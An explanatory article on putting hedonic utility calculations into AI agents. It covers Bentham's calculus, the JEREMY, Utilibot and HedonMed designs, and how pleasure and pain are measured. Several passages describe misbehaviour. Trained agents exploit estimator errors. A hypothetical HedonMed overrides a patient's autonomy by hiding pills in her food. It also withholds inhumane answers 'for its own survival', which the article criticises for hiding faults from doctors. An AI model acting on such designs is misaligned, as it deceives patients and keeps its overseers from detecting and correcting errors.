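# How to build a hedonic utility calculation into an AI agent's decisions

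## The calculation and its place in an agent's loop

Hedonic utility is the pleasure minus the pain in someone's experience, expressed as a number. A hedonic utility calculation estimates that number for everyone an action would affect, does the same for each alternative, and favours the action with the highest total. It comes from hedonistic utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right act is the one that produces the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, counting everybody. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham described a procedure for working out that balance in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). In the early 2000s, researchers in machine ethics, the field that tries to make machines behave acceptably towards people, began to treat his procedure as programmable. Anderson and Anderson (2011), in *Philosophical Concerns with Machine Ethics*, call it "moral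 arithmetic", a phrase they credit to Bentham.

An agent is a program, with or without a body, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions. For example, a home robot can vacuum the living room now or in three hours. Ana may be asleep in the next room, while Ben is awake and bothered by the dust. The noise frightens the dog.

### What the number measures

Economists have used the word "utility" for two different quantities, and an agent built on the wrong one will choose the wrong actions. *Back to Bentham* (Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin, 1997) calls them decision utility and experienced utility. Decision utility is the weight an outcome carries in a person's choices, which an observer infers from what the person picks. Experienced utility is how good or bad an experience feels to the person having it, which is what Bentham meant by the word.

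Their illustration is a patient with profound amnesia who has two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left shocks him when he takes out the toast, and he gasps and pulls back his hand. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he has no preference between the toasters. An agent that learned his preferences from his choices would score the toasters as equal, while one that calculated hedonic utility would steer him to the toaster on the right.

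Kahneman and colleagues use the case only to separate feeling from preference, but it also separates feeling from life satisfaction and health, which a designer might measure instead. Life satisfaction is a person's considered judgement of how their life is going. The OECD's (2025) guidelines on measuring subjective well-being list such judgements separately from affect, meaning feelings and emotional states. If the patient is asked how satisfied he is with his life, the shocks will not lower his answer, since he cannot remember them. A mild shock may also leave no injury for a doctor to find, and health is at most one constituent of how well a life is going, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry. Designers are drawn to these substitutes because they are convenient. The OECD reports that close to 90% of its member states collect life satisfaction data in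 national household surveys, while their approaches to measuring affect still differ.

The agent's own reward is also distinct from the patient's hedonic utility. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program improves by trial and error, the reward is the number that a learning algorithm adjusts the policy to increase, and its definition doesn't involve feeling. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation. A kitchen robot rewarded for each slice of toast it delivered would earn the same reward with either toaster. A designer can set the reward equal to an estimate of the patient's hedonic utility, and the two will move together as long as the estimate is right. Where it is wrong, the learning algorithm still adjusts the policy to increase the reward, even if that lowers the patient's hedonic utility.

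None of this shows that hedonic utility is the right thing to maximise. Kahneman and colleagues confine their analysis to situations in which a separate value judgement has already picked out experienced utility as a relevant criterion. Whoever writes the agent's specification makes that judgement, and many people would dispute it. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* essay argues that a preference view does more justice to individual autonomy, since on the happiness view one can imagine dissenters "dragged kicking and screaming into the pleasure chambers". A milder version of the problem arises at home if Ben tells the robot to leave the floor alone, but the robot estimates that he would feel better with a clean one. A purely hedonic calculation counts his refusal only through the annoyance he would feel at the robot for overruling him.

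A more technical objection comes from an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, which rejects hedonism for machines because, its author thinks, nobody can define pleasure or pain for arbitrary agents without falling back on preferences. The essay gives little argument for this, and a robot that deals with two people and a dog does not need a definition that covers every possible agent. But the worry has some merit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if we characterise pleasure as an experience that the subject wants to continue, hedonism becomes hard to tell apart from the theory that well-being consists in satisfied desires. A robot that infers the dog's fear from its bolting out of the room is already detecting something very like a preference.

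### From Bentham's list to a formula

In his fourth chapter Bentham names seven circumstances that make a pleasure or pain count for more or less. Most of them clearly correspond to parts of a modern formula.

| Bentham's dimension | What it means | Where it goes now |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity | How strong the feeling is | Moment utility: how good or bad an experience feels at one instant, with zero for neither |
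| Duration | How long it lasts | The sum of moment utility over time |
| Certainty | How likely it is | The probability of an outcome |
| Propinquity | How soon it comes | Dropped |
| Fecundity | The chance that more feelings of the same kind follow | The later part of a predicted outcome |
| Purity | The chance that feelings of the opposite kind do not follow | The later part of a predicted outcome |
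| Extent | How many people it reaches | The sum over individuals |

Bentham saw that fecundity and purity fit awkwardly on the list because, strictly, they are properties of the act and hardly of the pleasure. If the noise wakes Ana and leaves her irritable all evening, her irritability is a further pain. A prediction that covers the evening already includes that pain, so a separate term for fecundity would count it twice.

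Propinquity, or nearness in time, is the only dimension the calculation really loses. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, kept intensity and duration but held that it is reasonable to disregard propinquity except where it reduces uncertainty. *Late Utilitarian Moral Theory and Its Development* observes that he gave no argument for this. Kahneman and colleagues argue that discounting the future makes sense, if it does at all, from the standpoint of someone choosing now, to whom immediate outcomes loom larger. The total of an experience has no such standpoint, so its date of evaluation is irrelevant. They add that discounting favours actions with immediate benefits and long-term harms, which include many self-destructive habits. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, finds philosophical problems both with this time neutrality and with the assumption that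 one can value each stretch of experience separately from those around it. For the robot, dropping propinquity means that an hour of relief for Ben this evening counts as much as an equally likely hour of relief now. Delay is still worse for Ben, because he spends three more hours in the dust, but the calculation counts those hours under duration.

With these choices made, the value of an action is

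V(a) = Σₒ Σᵢ P(o | a) × wᵢ × Uᵢ(o)

where

- a is an action the agent could take, such as vacuuming now, and V(a) is its value;
- o is an outcome, a whole course of events that might follow, with the after-effects included;
- P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and for each action these probabilities add up to one;
- i is an affected individual: Ana, Ben or the dog;
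- wᵢ is the welfare weight, the factor by which the agent multiplies that individual's estimate before adding;
- Uᵢ(o) is the individual's total experienced utility in that outcome, meaning moment utility summed over the time the experience lasts;
- the two Σ signs tell the agent to add up over all the outcomes and all the individuals.

Bentham's procedure follows a slightly different order. He subtracts each person's pain from their pleasure, then adds up the good balances and the bad ones separately. The answer is the same when every weight is set to one. Anderson and Anderson also have the agent count everyone equally, and JEREMY, an early program that computes a simple version of the formula, does the same.

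Only differences between actions matter to the choice. If the dog would suffer exactly as much from the vacuum in three hours as it would now, its fear lowers both values by the same amount, and the robot could leave it out without changing its decision. (It could not leave it out if a third option, such as a broom, were available.)

Some of the symbols are harder to fill in than others. Bentham remarked that people who price an estate consider how long they will hold it, how certain they are to get it and how soon, but never the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on how each owner uses it. Similarly, an agent can measure durations with a clock and roughly estimate probabilities from past frequencies, but it cannot directly measure intensity, which is part of Uᵢ(o), so it can only estimate V(a).

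Addition also has consequences that many people find hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a soul in heaven choosing between a fulfilling human life of eighty years and the life of an oyster, which has very faint pleasure but can last as long as the soul likes. If value is intensity summed over time, a long enough oyster life is worth more than the human one. Many people say they would choose the human life however long the oyster's lasted, though some would choose the oyster's. Summing across individuals raises the same problem. *Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022), a review of how computer scientists have turned ethical theories into working rules, gives the example of humiliating one person for everyone else's pleasure. If enough people enjoy it, their total pleasure outweighs that person's suffering, and the humiliation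 counts as the better outcome.

### One pass through the loop

An agent that uses the formula directly goes through seven steps for each decision.

1. It observes. The robot's sensors pick up dust on the floor, Ben on the sofa, a closed bedroom door and a dog under the table.
2. It lists the actions open to it, here vacuuming now and vacuuming in three hours. The list matters more than it may seem to, because no calculation can select an action that is missing from it.
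3. It predicts what would follow each action. This is the job of the world model, the part of an agent that predicts what will happen if it takes an action. "Vacuum now" branches: Ana is asleep and wakes, or she is asleep and sleeps through, or she was awake all along. The world model attaches a probability to each branch.
4. It estimates feelings. The hedonic estimator turns each predicted situation into an estimate of how Ana, Ben and the dog would feel in it, and for how long.
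5. It aggregates. The aggregation rule, in this case a weighted sum, combines the three individuals' estimates into one number for each branch, and the probabilities then combine the branches into one value for each action.
6. It chooses the action with the highest value and carries it out.
7. It observes again and compares the result with the prediction.

The estimator in step 4 needs information about the person's past as well as their present situation. In an example from Kahneman and colleagues, whether a strenuous walk or a book makes for the better afternoon depends on whether the person spent the morning playing tennis or working at a computer. Their method can add up moments independently only because it requires each moment's utility to include such effects already. So if Ana came home at dawn from a night shift, the estimator's inputs have to include that fact, because no later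 step will add it.

In step 7, an agent could learn from its mistakes. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a standard reinforcement learning method in which the algorithm compares its earlier estimate with the observed outcome after each choice, and uses the difference, called the prediction error, to correct the estimate. Here the error is harder to interpret because it can come from different parts of the system. Suppose the robot vacuums now and Ana comes out of the bedroom scowling. Perhaps the world model gave too little probability to her waking, or perhaps it was right about that and the hedonic estimator was wrong about how much she would mind. These faults need different repairs, and the overall error doesn't show which one occurred, so a sensible design stores the intermediate predictions as well as the final value. The robot also never observes Ana's feeling itself.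 Her scowl is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the feeling, and she may be scowling about something else. The robot also can't observe what would have happened if it had waited.

### Where the calculation sits

In the loop above, the agent calculates at run time, scoring plans before it chooses one. An engineer can inspect such an agent fairly easily. The record of a decision might show that the robot waited because Ana's broken sleep outweighed Ben's discomfort. If the household thinks the dog deserves a larger welfare weight, someone can change the weight, and the agent will use it in the next decision. The drawback is that the agent has to predict, estimate and add before everything it does. Bentham did not expect anyone, including legislators and judges, to follow the process strictly before every judgement, but he recommended keeping it in view as a standard to approach.

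A designer can instead run the calculation during training, where it supplies the reward. The robot practises in many simulated or real homes, the calculation scores how everyone fared, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy towards whatever scored well. Since the score applies to what happened in each trial, the agent may not need an explicit world model. Likely outcomes occur in more trials, which weights them by probability without a separate estimate of P(o | a). The finished robot might wait whenever the bedroom door is closed, without calculating anything. That makes it fast, but there is no longer a calculation to inspect for its reasons, and changing the dog's weight requires retraining. Errors in the hedonic estimator also do more damage here, because training tries many behaviours and keeps those that score well, including any that score well by mistake. Recent systems that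 train language models on emotion scores use this approach.

The calculation can also serve as a veto on actions that the agent has chosen on other grounds. An ordinary cleaning schedule selects "vacuum now" because the floor is dirty and the battery is full, and the hedonic calculation blocks the plan if its score is low enough. Woodgate and Ajmeri report a similar proposal from Kim and colleagues, who treat utilitarianism as one necessary condition for an ethical action rather than the sole principle. Taken strictly, that condition would rule out every action except the best one, and the other principles would only break ties. A usable veto therefore needs a looser limit. A fixed minimum for V(a) could rule out both vacuuming, because of Ana and the dog, and waiting, because of Ben. The robot would then need a default, and doing nothing would not be neutral because it harms Ben. Limiting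 how much worse the chosen action may be than the best available one avoids this problem, but the agent must then score the alternatives too, which loses most of the computation saved by scoring only the chosen action.

A manufacturer could combine these arrangements by training a policy on hedonic reward and then adding a run-time veto as a safeguard. The veto is a weaker safeguard than it appears if it uses the same hedonic estimator as the training. If that estimator wrongly scores Ana's silence as contentment, it will reward the noisy policy in training, and the veto won't block that policy in her home.

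## The early designs JEREMY, Utilibot and HedonMed

JEREMY, a program that Michael Anderson, Susan Leigh Anderson and Chris Armen first described in 2004, only adds up the hedonic values of each action and ranks the actions by total. It has no sensors, world model or hedonic estimator, so its user has to estimate how each action would make everyone feel and enter the estimates. In 2005 Christopher Cloos proposed Utilibot, a household robot that would make its own predictions, at first about health and only later about feelings. HedonMed, a hypothetical medical agent, came later as a reply to the Andersons, who had by then given up on hedonistic utilitarianism.

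### JEREMY

JEREMY's designers, an ethicist and two computer scientists, started with hedonistic utilitarianism because they thought it was the only theory that clearly tries to make ethics computable. In *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) describe an input screen where the user picks, for each person an action affects, one of five levels of feeling, from very pleasurable to very displeasurable, and one of three likelihoods. JEREMY converts the feelings to 2, 1, 0, −1 or −2, and the likelihoods to 0.8 (very likely), 0.5 (somewhat likely) or 0.2 (not very likely). It multiplies the two numbers for each person, then adds the products to get the action's total. If two actions tie for the highest total, it shows both, since the theory counts them as equally right.

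Suppose Ben is choosing between watching a film with the sound turned up and playing cards with Ana. He would very likely love the film, but the noise might annoy her a little. He would very likely enjoy the cards somewhat, and she might too.

| Action | Ben | Ana | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: film | 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 | −1 × 0.5 = −0.5 | 1.1 |
| B: cards | 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 | 1.3 |

JEREMY recommends the cards, but its inputs don't include how long each feeling lasts. If the film gives Ben three hours of pleasure and every other effect lasts one hour, his part of the sum becomes 2 × 0.8 × 3 = 4.8, and the film wins by 4.3 to 1.3. (The unit is now the point-hour, one point of moment utility lasting one hour.) Ben can't make up for the missing input by scoring the film higher, because his pleasure is already at the top of the scale. JEREMY's designers knew that duration mattered,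 and a formula the Andersons published in 2007 multiplies intensity, duration and probability.

The result is just as sensitive to the likelihood values. If "somewhat likely" had stood for 0.3 instead of 0.5, the film would have won by 1.3 to 1.1 even without the extra hours. Someone who calls an effect somewhat likely could reasonably mean either number. The problem is worse for remote risks because the lowest available likelihood is 0.2. A one-in-a-thousand chance of harm therefore counts 200 times as much as it should if the user enters it, and not at all if the user leaves it out.

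Anderson and colleagues conclude that machines can follow the theory at least as well as people can, given the same data. They say an ideal version of JEREMY would do the arithmetic strictly, treat everyone impartially and consider all possible actions. JEREMY does the arithmetic strictly, but a program that takes its numbers from Ben is only as impartial as Ben, who may overrate his own pleasure and underrate Ana's annoyance. It will also consider headphones only if he thinks of them. "Given the same data" is therefore a major qualification, because getting the data is the hard part of a hedonic calculation.

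### Utilibot

In *The Utilibot Project*, Cloos (2005) wanted a robot that could gather those data itself. His concern was safety. He reports that 12 million nonfatal accidental injuries happen in American homes each year, and a robot that mops floors and boils water could easily add to them. Earlier designers had restricted a robot's movements during risky tasks, which he compares to hard-coding safety. He proposed that the robot should instead work out which action was best for the person it lived with, whatever it was doing.

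The design has four main parts. Three are Bayesian networks or extensions of them. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects in which each link carries a probability.

- The user network models the person's health. It contains links such as the probability of a stroke given high blood pressure, and a medical questionnaire adjusts these to the individual. A wearable monitor supplies heart, temperature, blood pressure and breathing readings. From the current readings, the network predicts which state of health the person is likely to enter next.
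- The environment network does the same for hazards such as medicines, gas, cleaning products and wet floors. It also produces a map of the house that shows where an injury is likely.
- The decision network joins the other two and adds the robot's possible actions and the utility of each outcome.
- The planner handles sequences of actions. It turns the decision network into a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible states, the chance of moving from one to another under each action, and a reward for each state. It then computes the best action for every state the robot might enter.

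Mopping shows why the planner is necessary. A wet kitchen floor is dangerous only if somebody walks on it, so before it starts, the robot has to learn when the person usually passes through, check their calendar, and perhaps ask whether they'll need the kitchen in the next twenty minutes. A network that scores one action at a time would not account for the benefit of asking first.

Utilities in version 1.0 run from −1000 for death to +1000 for optimal vital signs. In Cloos's example, if a body temperature of 108°F (about 42°C) is fatal, temperatures of 108°F and above score −1000, while a high but nonfatal fever of 104°F (40°C) might score −800. He argues that the scale isn't arbitrary because biology determines what is optimal for a human being, such as a blood pressure of 120/80.

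Biology may fix the ends of the scale, but it doesn't fix the −800 assigned to a fever, and that number affects which risks the robot takes. Suppose a drug restores a feverish patient to perfect health 15% of the time and kills them the other 85%. Its expected utility is 0.15 × 1000 + 0.85 × (−1000) = −700. That is higher than −800, so the robot would give the drug if the only alternative were to leave the fever as it is. Cloos offers −800 only as an illustration, and a designer could easily choose a milder number. But the designer would still have to decide how much risk of death is acceptable to cure a fever, which the patient's temperature doesn't determine.

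The planner's rewards raise a similar difficulty. When the person is having a stroke, Cloos would give a high positive reward for finding the phone or the person and a negative reward for every other state, so that the robot doesn't take a slow, cautious route. Reaching a phone is only a proxy for doing the person good. The designer chooses it in advance because it usually leads to help, and the robot would earn the same reward even if the phone were dead.

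Version 1.0 does not yet make a hedonic calculation. It would give a dangerous heart rhythm a poor score even if the person couldn't feel it, and loneliness would barely affect the score because it hardly shows in the vital signs. Cloos defends this choice by treating well-being as proper functioning, which begins with health and safety. The restriction is sensible for a first robot. Death and serious injury also destroy a great deal of future pleasure, so a robot that prevents them will usually do well by the hedonic standard too. But it can't tell whether Ana would rather have the mopping done while she is out.

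Cloos adds pleasure and pain only in version 2.0, which he sketches briefly. He would measure utility by Bentham's standard, using Kahneman's work on experienced utility, and have the person fill in a questionnaire about how they experience their own health. The robot would allow for errors in its sensors, suggest exercise, read books aloud and listen to the person's worries. But a health questionnaire can't measure how much somebody minds the mop right now, so the design still lacks a hedonic estimator. Version 3.0 adds a second person and game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. Game theory might help the robot predict how Ana will react to something Ben does, but it doesn't give the robot a way to weigh his relief against her discomfort.

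Cloos calls the paper a sketch of a potential implementation and reports neither a working robot nor a trial of any version. Tolmeijer et al. (2020) surveyed such designs in *Implementations in Machine Ethics* and found that most authors focused on sketching an idea and few provided source code.

### HedonMed

Cloos argues that utility is the standard that makes an action right, but that an agent may use some other procedure to choose. Cloos uses this distinction to answer the complaint that nobody can compute every consequence. The philosophers Comstock and Lucas make a related distinction in *Do Machines Have Prima Facie Duties?*, where they describe HedonMed, an imagined future agent that needs technology unavailable when they wrote.

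JEREMY looks for the highest total, whereas HedonMed "satisfices", an economics term for accepting any option that is good enough. Comstock and Lucas count an action as good enough if it makes some people happier without making anyone unhappy. HedonMed finds all such actions and carries out any one of them. In Ben's case, it would pick the cards however long the film lasted, because the film would annoy Ana.

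When HedonMed predicts that it won't finish calculating in time, or lacks the necessary information, it uses rules of thumb. It keeps calculating in the meantime, and the result replaces the rule as soon as it is ready. The idea comes from the philosopher R. M. Hare. He held that the action with the best consequences is the right one, but that people in ordinary life, who are short of time and facts, should follow the familiar rules about rights and duties. HedonMed's design follows Gary Varner's reading of Hare, which compares these rules to the instrument landing system that guides a pilot who can't see the way.

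In one example, a hospice patient wonders whether to take morphine. One relative argues that it will dull the patient's last days and set a poor example to the family. Others reply that the relative underrates the pain, and that addiction hardly matters over so short a time. Until somebody establishes and weighs the facts, the patient can follow rules such as "take the medicine the doctor prescribes" and accept the morphine.

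Here the rules happen to agree. If the list also included a rule against distressing one's family, HedonMed would need a way to choose between rules, and it doesn't have one. The trigger for the fallback is also weak. HedonMed switches to the rules when it detects that it has too little information, but an agent with a bad hedonic estimator may assign high confidence to a wrong estimate, and it will then complete the calculation and act on it. Varner's version of the rules offers some protection against this, because people who have absorbed them hesitate to break them even when clear thinking indicates that doing so would increase happiness. HedonMed lacks this protection because it doesn't check a completed calculation against the rules.

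The definition of "good enough" causes more trouble. Like a veto with a fixed minimum, it can leave the vacuuming robot with no acceptable action. Comstock and Lucas run into the same problem with a case of their own, in which Paul has a small, tolerable pain and Peter will die without the same medicine. A doctor who follows their theory, they say, will not hesitate to put Peter first. Yet their definition doesn't deliver that answer:

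- If the comparison is with leaving the medicine in the cupboard, giving it to Peter makes nobody worse off, so it passes. But giving it to Paul passes as well, since Peter would have died anyway, and HedonMed may then choose either.
- If the comparison is with giving the medicine to the other man, each choice costs somebody something, and neither passes.

The agent reliably saves Peter only if it adds up the two men's welfare and chooses the option with the larger total, as JEREMY would. The paper also requires that no informed and reasonable person could reject the choice, which might rule out letting Peter die. But then the decision would rest on a judgement about what is reasonable, not on a calculation of happiness. The paper ends by giving such agents one duty, to produce the greatest good, which is again a form of maximising.

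### The individual-rights objection

Anderson and colleagues judge a moral theory by whether it is consistent, complete, practical and in agreement with the intuitions of expert ethicists. They think hedonistic utilitarianism can pass the first three tests, but say most ethicists believe it fails the last because it can permit violating one person's rights to produce greater total pleasure. Their example is killing one unimportant person to save five important ones. John Stuart Mill tried to show that the principle of utility can account for justice, but Anderson and colleagues report that ethicists generally remain unconvinced.

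JEREMY gives the answer they fear. If the victim would find his death very displeasurable (−2), each of the five would be very pleased to live (+2), and every effect is very likely, the total for killing him is 5 × 1.6 − 1.6 = 6.4. If he would die painlessly, the user can only enter zero for him, because the program counts only the pleasure or displeasure he would experience. A better program would count the years of pleasure he loses. But if each of the five has as much to lose as he does, their combined years would still outweigh his, so the objection would still apply.

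Some of JEREMY's other bad answers arise only because its scale makes the worst pain just twice as strong as a mild pleasure. One person who is very likely to be in agony scores −1.6, and three people who are very likely to be somewhat pleased score 2.4 in total, so the program would approve the agony. A designer can fix this by extending the scale downwards. But on any scale, a large enough crowd can still outweigh one person, as in the case of the humiliation that everyone else enjoys. *Macro Ethics Principles for Responsible AI Systems (2022)*, citing the 2004 paper on JEREMY, adds the objection that the calculation can be unjust because it can conflict with what people deserve. Two people who would enjoy a reward equally get the same score, even if only one of them earned it.

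The Andersons and Armen therefore turned to the philosopher W. D. Ross, who proposed seven duties, among them keeping promises, doing good and avoiding harm. Ross's duties are prima facie, meaning each one binds unless a stronger duty overrides it. The duty to avoid harm is stronger than the duty to do good, so under his theory it is wrong to kill one person to save five. Ross left other conflicts to intuition. The Andersons and Armen thought this would let people rationalise whatever they felt like doing, so they looked for a decision procedure.

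The result was MedEthEx, a program that advises health workers on a single dilemma, whether to accept a competent adult's refusal of treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. Ethicists score both options for avoiding harm, doing good and respecting autonomy, using the same −2 to 2 range as JEREMY. The program learns from cases on which the ethicists agree. From four of the 18 possible cases, it derived a principle that covers the rest: the health worker should challenge the refusal if it isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either cause any harm or lose the patient a serious benefit. MedEthEx keeps part of Bentham's approach, since the score for each duty takes account of intensity, duration and the number of people affected.

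One of the training cases shows how far this departs from a hedonic calculation. A patient refuses an antibiotic because of long-standing religious beliefs, and will probably die without it. The experts say the health worker should accept his decision because it is fully autonomous. A hedonic agent would probably try again to persuade him, since another conversation would irritate him somewhat but might save years of his life. Neither option forces the drug on him, so this conflict is much milder than the one over killing one person to save five, and it isn't obvious that the experts are right.

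MedEthEx shows that a program can turn agreed judgements into a usable rule, but it is weak evidence against hedonistic utilitarianism. It counts as a success because it agrees with the ethicists who supplied the cases, and agreement with ethicists was the same test that utilitarianism had failed. It also has only two actions to choose between and one patient to consider, so its cases never involve a choice between one person's rights and a benefit to others.

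The Andersons say that Ross's duties allow for needed exceptions. Comstock and Lucas reply that this may beg the question, since the exceptions people ordinarily make may themselves be unjustified. HedonMed would start from much the same expert judgements as the Andersons' programs, but it would treat them as provisional and would break an accepted duty if enough information showed that doing so led to good enough results. Their objection is fair, because moral intuitions have often been wrong and a program that can only reproduce them will reproduce their mistakes.

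They are less fair to the theory they reject. They describe Ross's duties as absolute, though a prima facie duty is by definition one that something else can override. They also use the example of the Andersons' later robot, EthEl, which reminds a patient to take her medicine, and add up its scores for the three duties. But Anderson and colleagues had rejected simple linear weights for MedEthEx because they thought weights couldn't capture how duties interact.

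HedonMed's designers answer the objection about rights by arguing that a hedonic agent will respect autonomy because people are happier when they feel in control of their lives. That is true of most people most of the time. But if Edith's control matters only for how it makes her feel, hiding the pill in her yoghurt does her no wrong as long as she never finds out. The designers accept that HedonMed will, on rare occasions, override Edith's autonomy when her welfare requires it. Someone who believes in rights will object that she is entitled to refuse the pill whether or not she would notice it.

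As another safeguard, Comstock and Lucas would have HedonMed predict how people will react to its decisions. If a choice was so inhumane that everyone would agree to switch the agent off, HedonMed would have a decisive reason not to recommend it. This protects people only from violations that others would discover and condemn. It also makes the agent harder to supervise. Doctors need to know when HedonMed's calculation has reached an inhumane answer, because that is a sign that something in it is broken. If the agent withholds such answers for what Comstock and Lucas call "its own survival", it hides the fault from them.

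The definition of "good enough" could have supported a stronger reply to the rights objection. If HedonMed may not make anyone unhappy, it can't kill one frightened person to save five, whatever the total. But the same condition leaves it with no acceptable action in an ordinary household and prevents it from reliably putting Peter's life before Paul's pain. Once the condition is relaxed and the larger total decides, the rights objection applies to HedonMed as it did to JEREMY.

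Most machine ethicists seem to have preferred duties, or at least to have found them easier to program. Tolmeijer et al. classify fifteen papers as purely duty-based and nine as purely consequentialist, and four of the fifteen are by the Andersons and their collaborators. In the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Michael Anderson allows that net good may be the only thing that matters morally, but he defends separate duties by arguing that they help to explain a decision. This argument is more modest than the argument from rights, and storing a hedonic agent's intermediate estimates partly answers it.

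A designer can also use the utilitarian sum as one factor among others in a decision. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning (2025)* treats it as one "moral consideration", a formal way of scoring what happens when an action moves the world from one state to another. In an example about lost insulin, a death has an assumed score of −10 under act utilitarianism. The designer has to get that number from elsewhere because the formalism doesn't determine it.

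## Representing pleasure and pain as numbers

A sum like JEREMY's is meaningful only if zero stands for an experience that feels neither good nor bad and the steps between the numbers are equal. Intensity also has to trade off against duration, so that an hour at −4 is as bad as four hours at −1.

The vacuuming robot relies on all of this. Suppose Ana will be up and out with the dog in three hours. Ben will hear the noise either way, but if the robot waits until then, he will be the only one who does. The invented values below compare vacuuming now with waiting.

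| | Change in moment utility | Hours | Point-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −4 | 0.5 | −2 |
| Ben | +1 | 3 | +3 |
| Dog | −5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Total | | | −1.5 |

If these outcomes are certain and every welfare weight is one, vacuuming now is 1.5 point-hours worse, and the robot waits.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

The numbers on an ordinal scale give only an order, like finishing places in a race. An interval scale, such as Celsius, also has equal steps, so the rise from 10 to 20 degrees equals the rise from 20 to 30. But the zero in Celsius is a convention, so 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. A ratio scale, such as length or duration, has equal steps and a zero that means there is none of the quantity.

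| Scale | Changes that lose no information | What an agent may compute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any relabelling that keeps the order | Which of two moments feels better |
| Interval | Multiplying by a positive number, adding a constant | Differences and averages; totals, if every option covers the same stretch of conscious time |
| Ratio | Multiplying by a positive number | Totals over unequal times; "twice as bad" |

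An ordinal scale doesn't give the robot enough information to decide. If its hedonic estimator gets only the order of the three feelings right, −5, −4 and 1 are equivalent to −3, −2 and 1. But with the second set, the dog loses 1.5 point-hours, Ana loses 1 and Ben still gains 3, so the total becomes +0.5 and the robot vacuums.

An interval scale prevents that mistake but leaves the zero open. Often this is harmless, because a constant added to every score raises both options equally. It does harm when an action changes how long somebody is conscious. Suppose the estimator reports moods from 0 to 20, with 10 as neutral, and the program records a sleeping person as 0 because there is no mood to score. Ana, awake and cross at −4, now scores 6. Waking her for half an hour therefore seems to give her 3 point-hours when it actually costs her 2, and the robot starts the vacuum. The same bug in a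 hospital would make an agent reluctant to sedate a patient in severe pain. (A model that has only learned which of two situations feels better has no neutral point at all, unless the designer supplies one.)

Kahneman and colleagues think people can identify the neutral point reliably, and they compare it to temperature. If someone puts one hand in a pail of warm water and the other in a slightly warmer pail, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. They hold that the stimulus that feels neutral varies with context but the neutral experience itself stays the same, and that this gives some support to comparisons between people. The demonstration is better evidence that the stimulus varies than that the experience stays the same. Someone who has had backache for years may call an ordinary day neutral because the pain no longer stands out, or because it no longer hurts, and the word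 "neutral" doesn't distinguish the two.

### From moments to a total

In 1881 the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The quantity of happiness between two times would be the area between the curve and the zero line. Kahneman and colleagues worked out what one has to accept for that area to be the right measure. They start with three conditions on a person's record of moment utility over time:

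1. Adding a neutral stretch to an experience leaves its total utility unchanged.
2. Raising moment utility at any point never lowers the total.
3. Replacing one part of an experience with a part that has a higher total raises the total of the whole.

From these, with some technical assumptions, they prove that total utility ranks experiences by

∫ v(u(t)) dt

where u(t) is moment utility at time t, and v is a function that never decreases and gives zero for a neutral moment. The proof cuts the available time into equal slots. Condition 3 makes the value of each slot independent of what fills the others, so the total is a sum with one term per slot. Condition 1 makes a given feeling, with neutral time all around it, worth the same in any slot, so every term uses the same function. Cutting the slots ever finer turns the sum into an integral.

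The theorem requires only that the raw scores rank experiences correctly and put zero in the right place. The function v converts those scores into numbers that can be multiplied by duration. If half an hour at a score of −4 is exactly as bad for Ana as two hours at −1, then v(−4) is four times v(−1). If it is as bad as five hours at −1, the ratio is ten, even though the scores differ by a factor of four. "Ten times as intense" therefore has a definite meaning, provided that somebody can judge which durations make two experiences equally good or bad.

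A fourth condition removes v. It requires that two experiences keep their order if both improve by the same number of points for the same length of time. Kahneman and colleagues show that conditions 1, 2 and 4 hold exactly when total utility ranks experiences by the plain integral of u(t). The robot's table uses this simpler version, as in −4 multiplied by half an hour.

People can reasonably dispute several of these conditions. The first rules out judging an experience by its average, so adding a few neutral days to a week's holiday does not make it worse. The conditions also imply that the total depends only on the time spent at each level, not on the order. A year of illness followed by a year of health therefore has the same total as the reverse, though many people would prefer the life that improves. Mitrouchev's doubts about valuing each stretch of experience separately apply to condition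 3. The analysis also assumes that the scale's calibration stays the same throughout, which Kahneman and colleagues concede is probably false when comparing someone's experiences as a baby and as an adult.

Most of these conditions hardly matter for a decision about half an hour of vacuuming, but the fourth does, because it makes a step from −10 to −9 worth exactly as much as a step from 0 to 1. A rating scale doesn't guarantee that, so a designer who leaves out v is assuming that the two steps are equal.

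### Felt pain and remembered pain

The integral requires a reading for every moment. It is much easier to ask people afterwards how an experience was, but how long it lasted has little effect on their answers.

The best-known demonstration comes from *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), in which 32 male students held a hand in painfully cold water twice. The short trial lasted 60 seconds at 14°C. The long trial, with the other hand, began with the same 60 seconds and continued for another 30 while the water warmed to about 15°C, which most students still found unpleasant, but less so. Half the students had the long trial first. Throughout both trials, they turned a dial to rate their discomfort from 0 to 14. When the experimenter let them choose which trial to repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the long one.

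The long trial contained all the pain of the short one, plus more. For the 21 students whose discomfort clearly fell at the end, the average reading dropped from 8.5 at 60 seconds to 4.4 at 90 seconds. If it fell steadily, the extra half-minute added about 190 point-seconds of pain. But the average of the worst and last moments, which psychologists call the peak-end average, was about 8.5 for the short trial and about 6.5 for the long one, and 17 of the 21 preferred the long trial. The other eleven students, who felt little or no relief, split six to five in favour of the short one. In a repeat without the dial, 24 of 37 students chose the long trial, so the result did not depend on the dial. Most students knew which trial had lasted longer but didn't use that knowledge when they chose.

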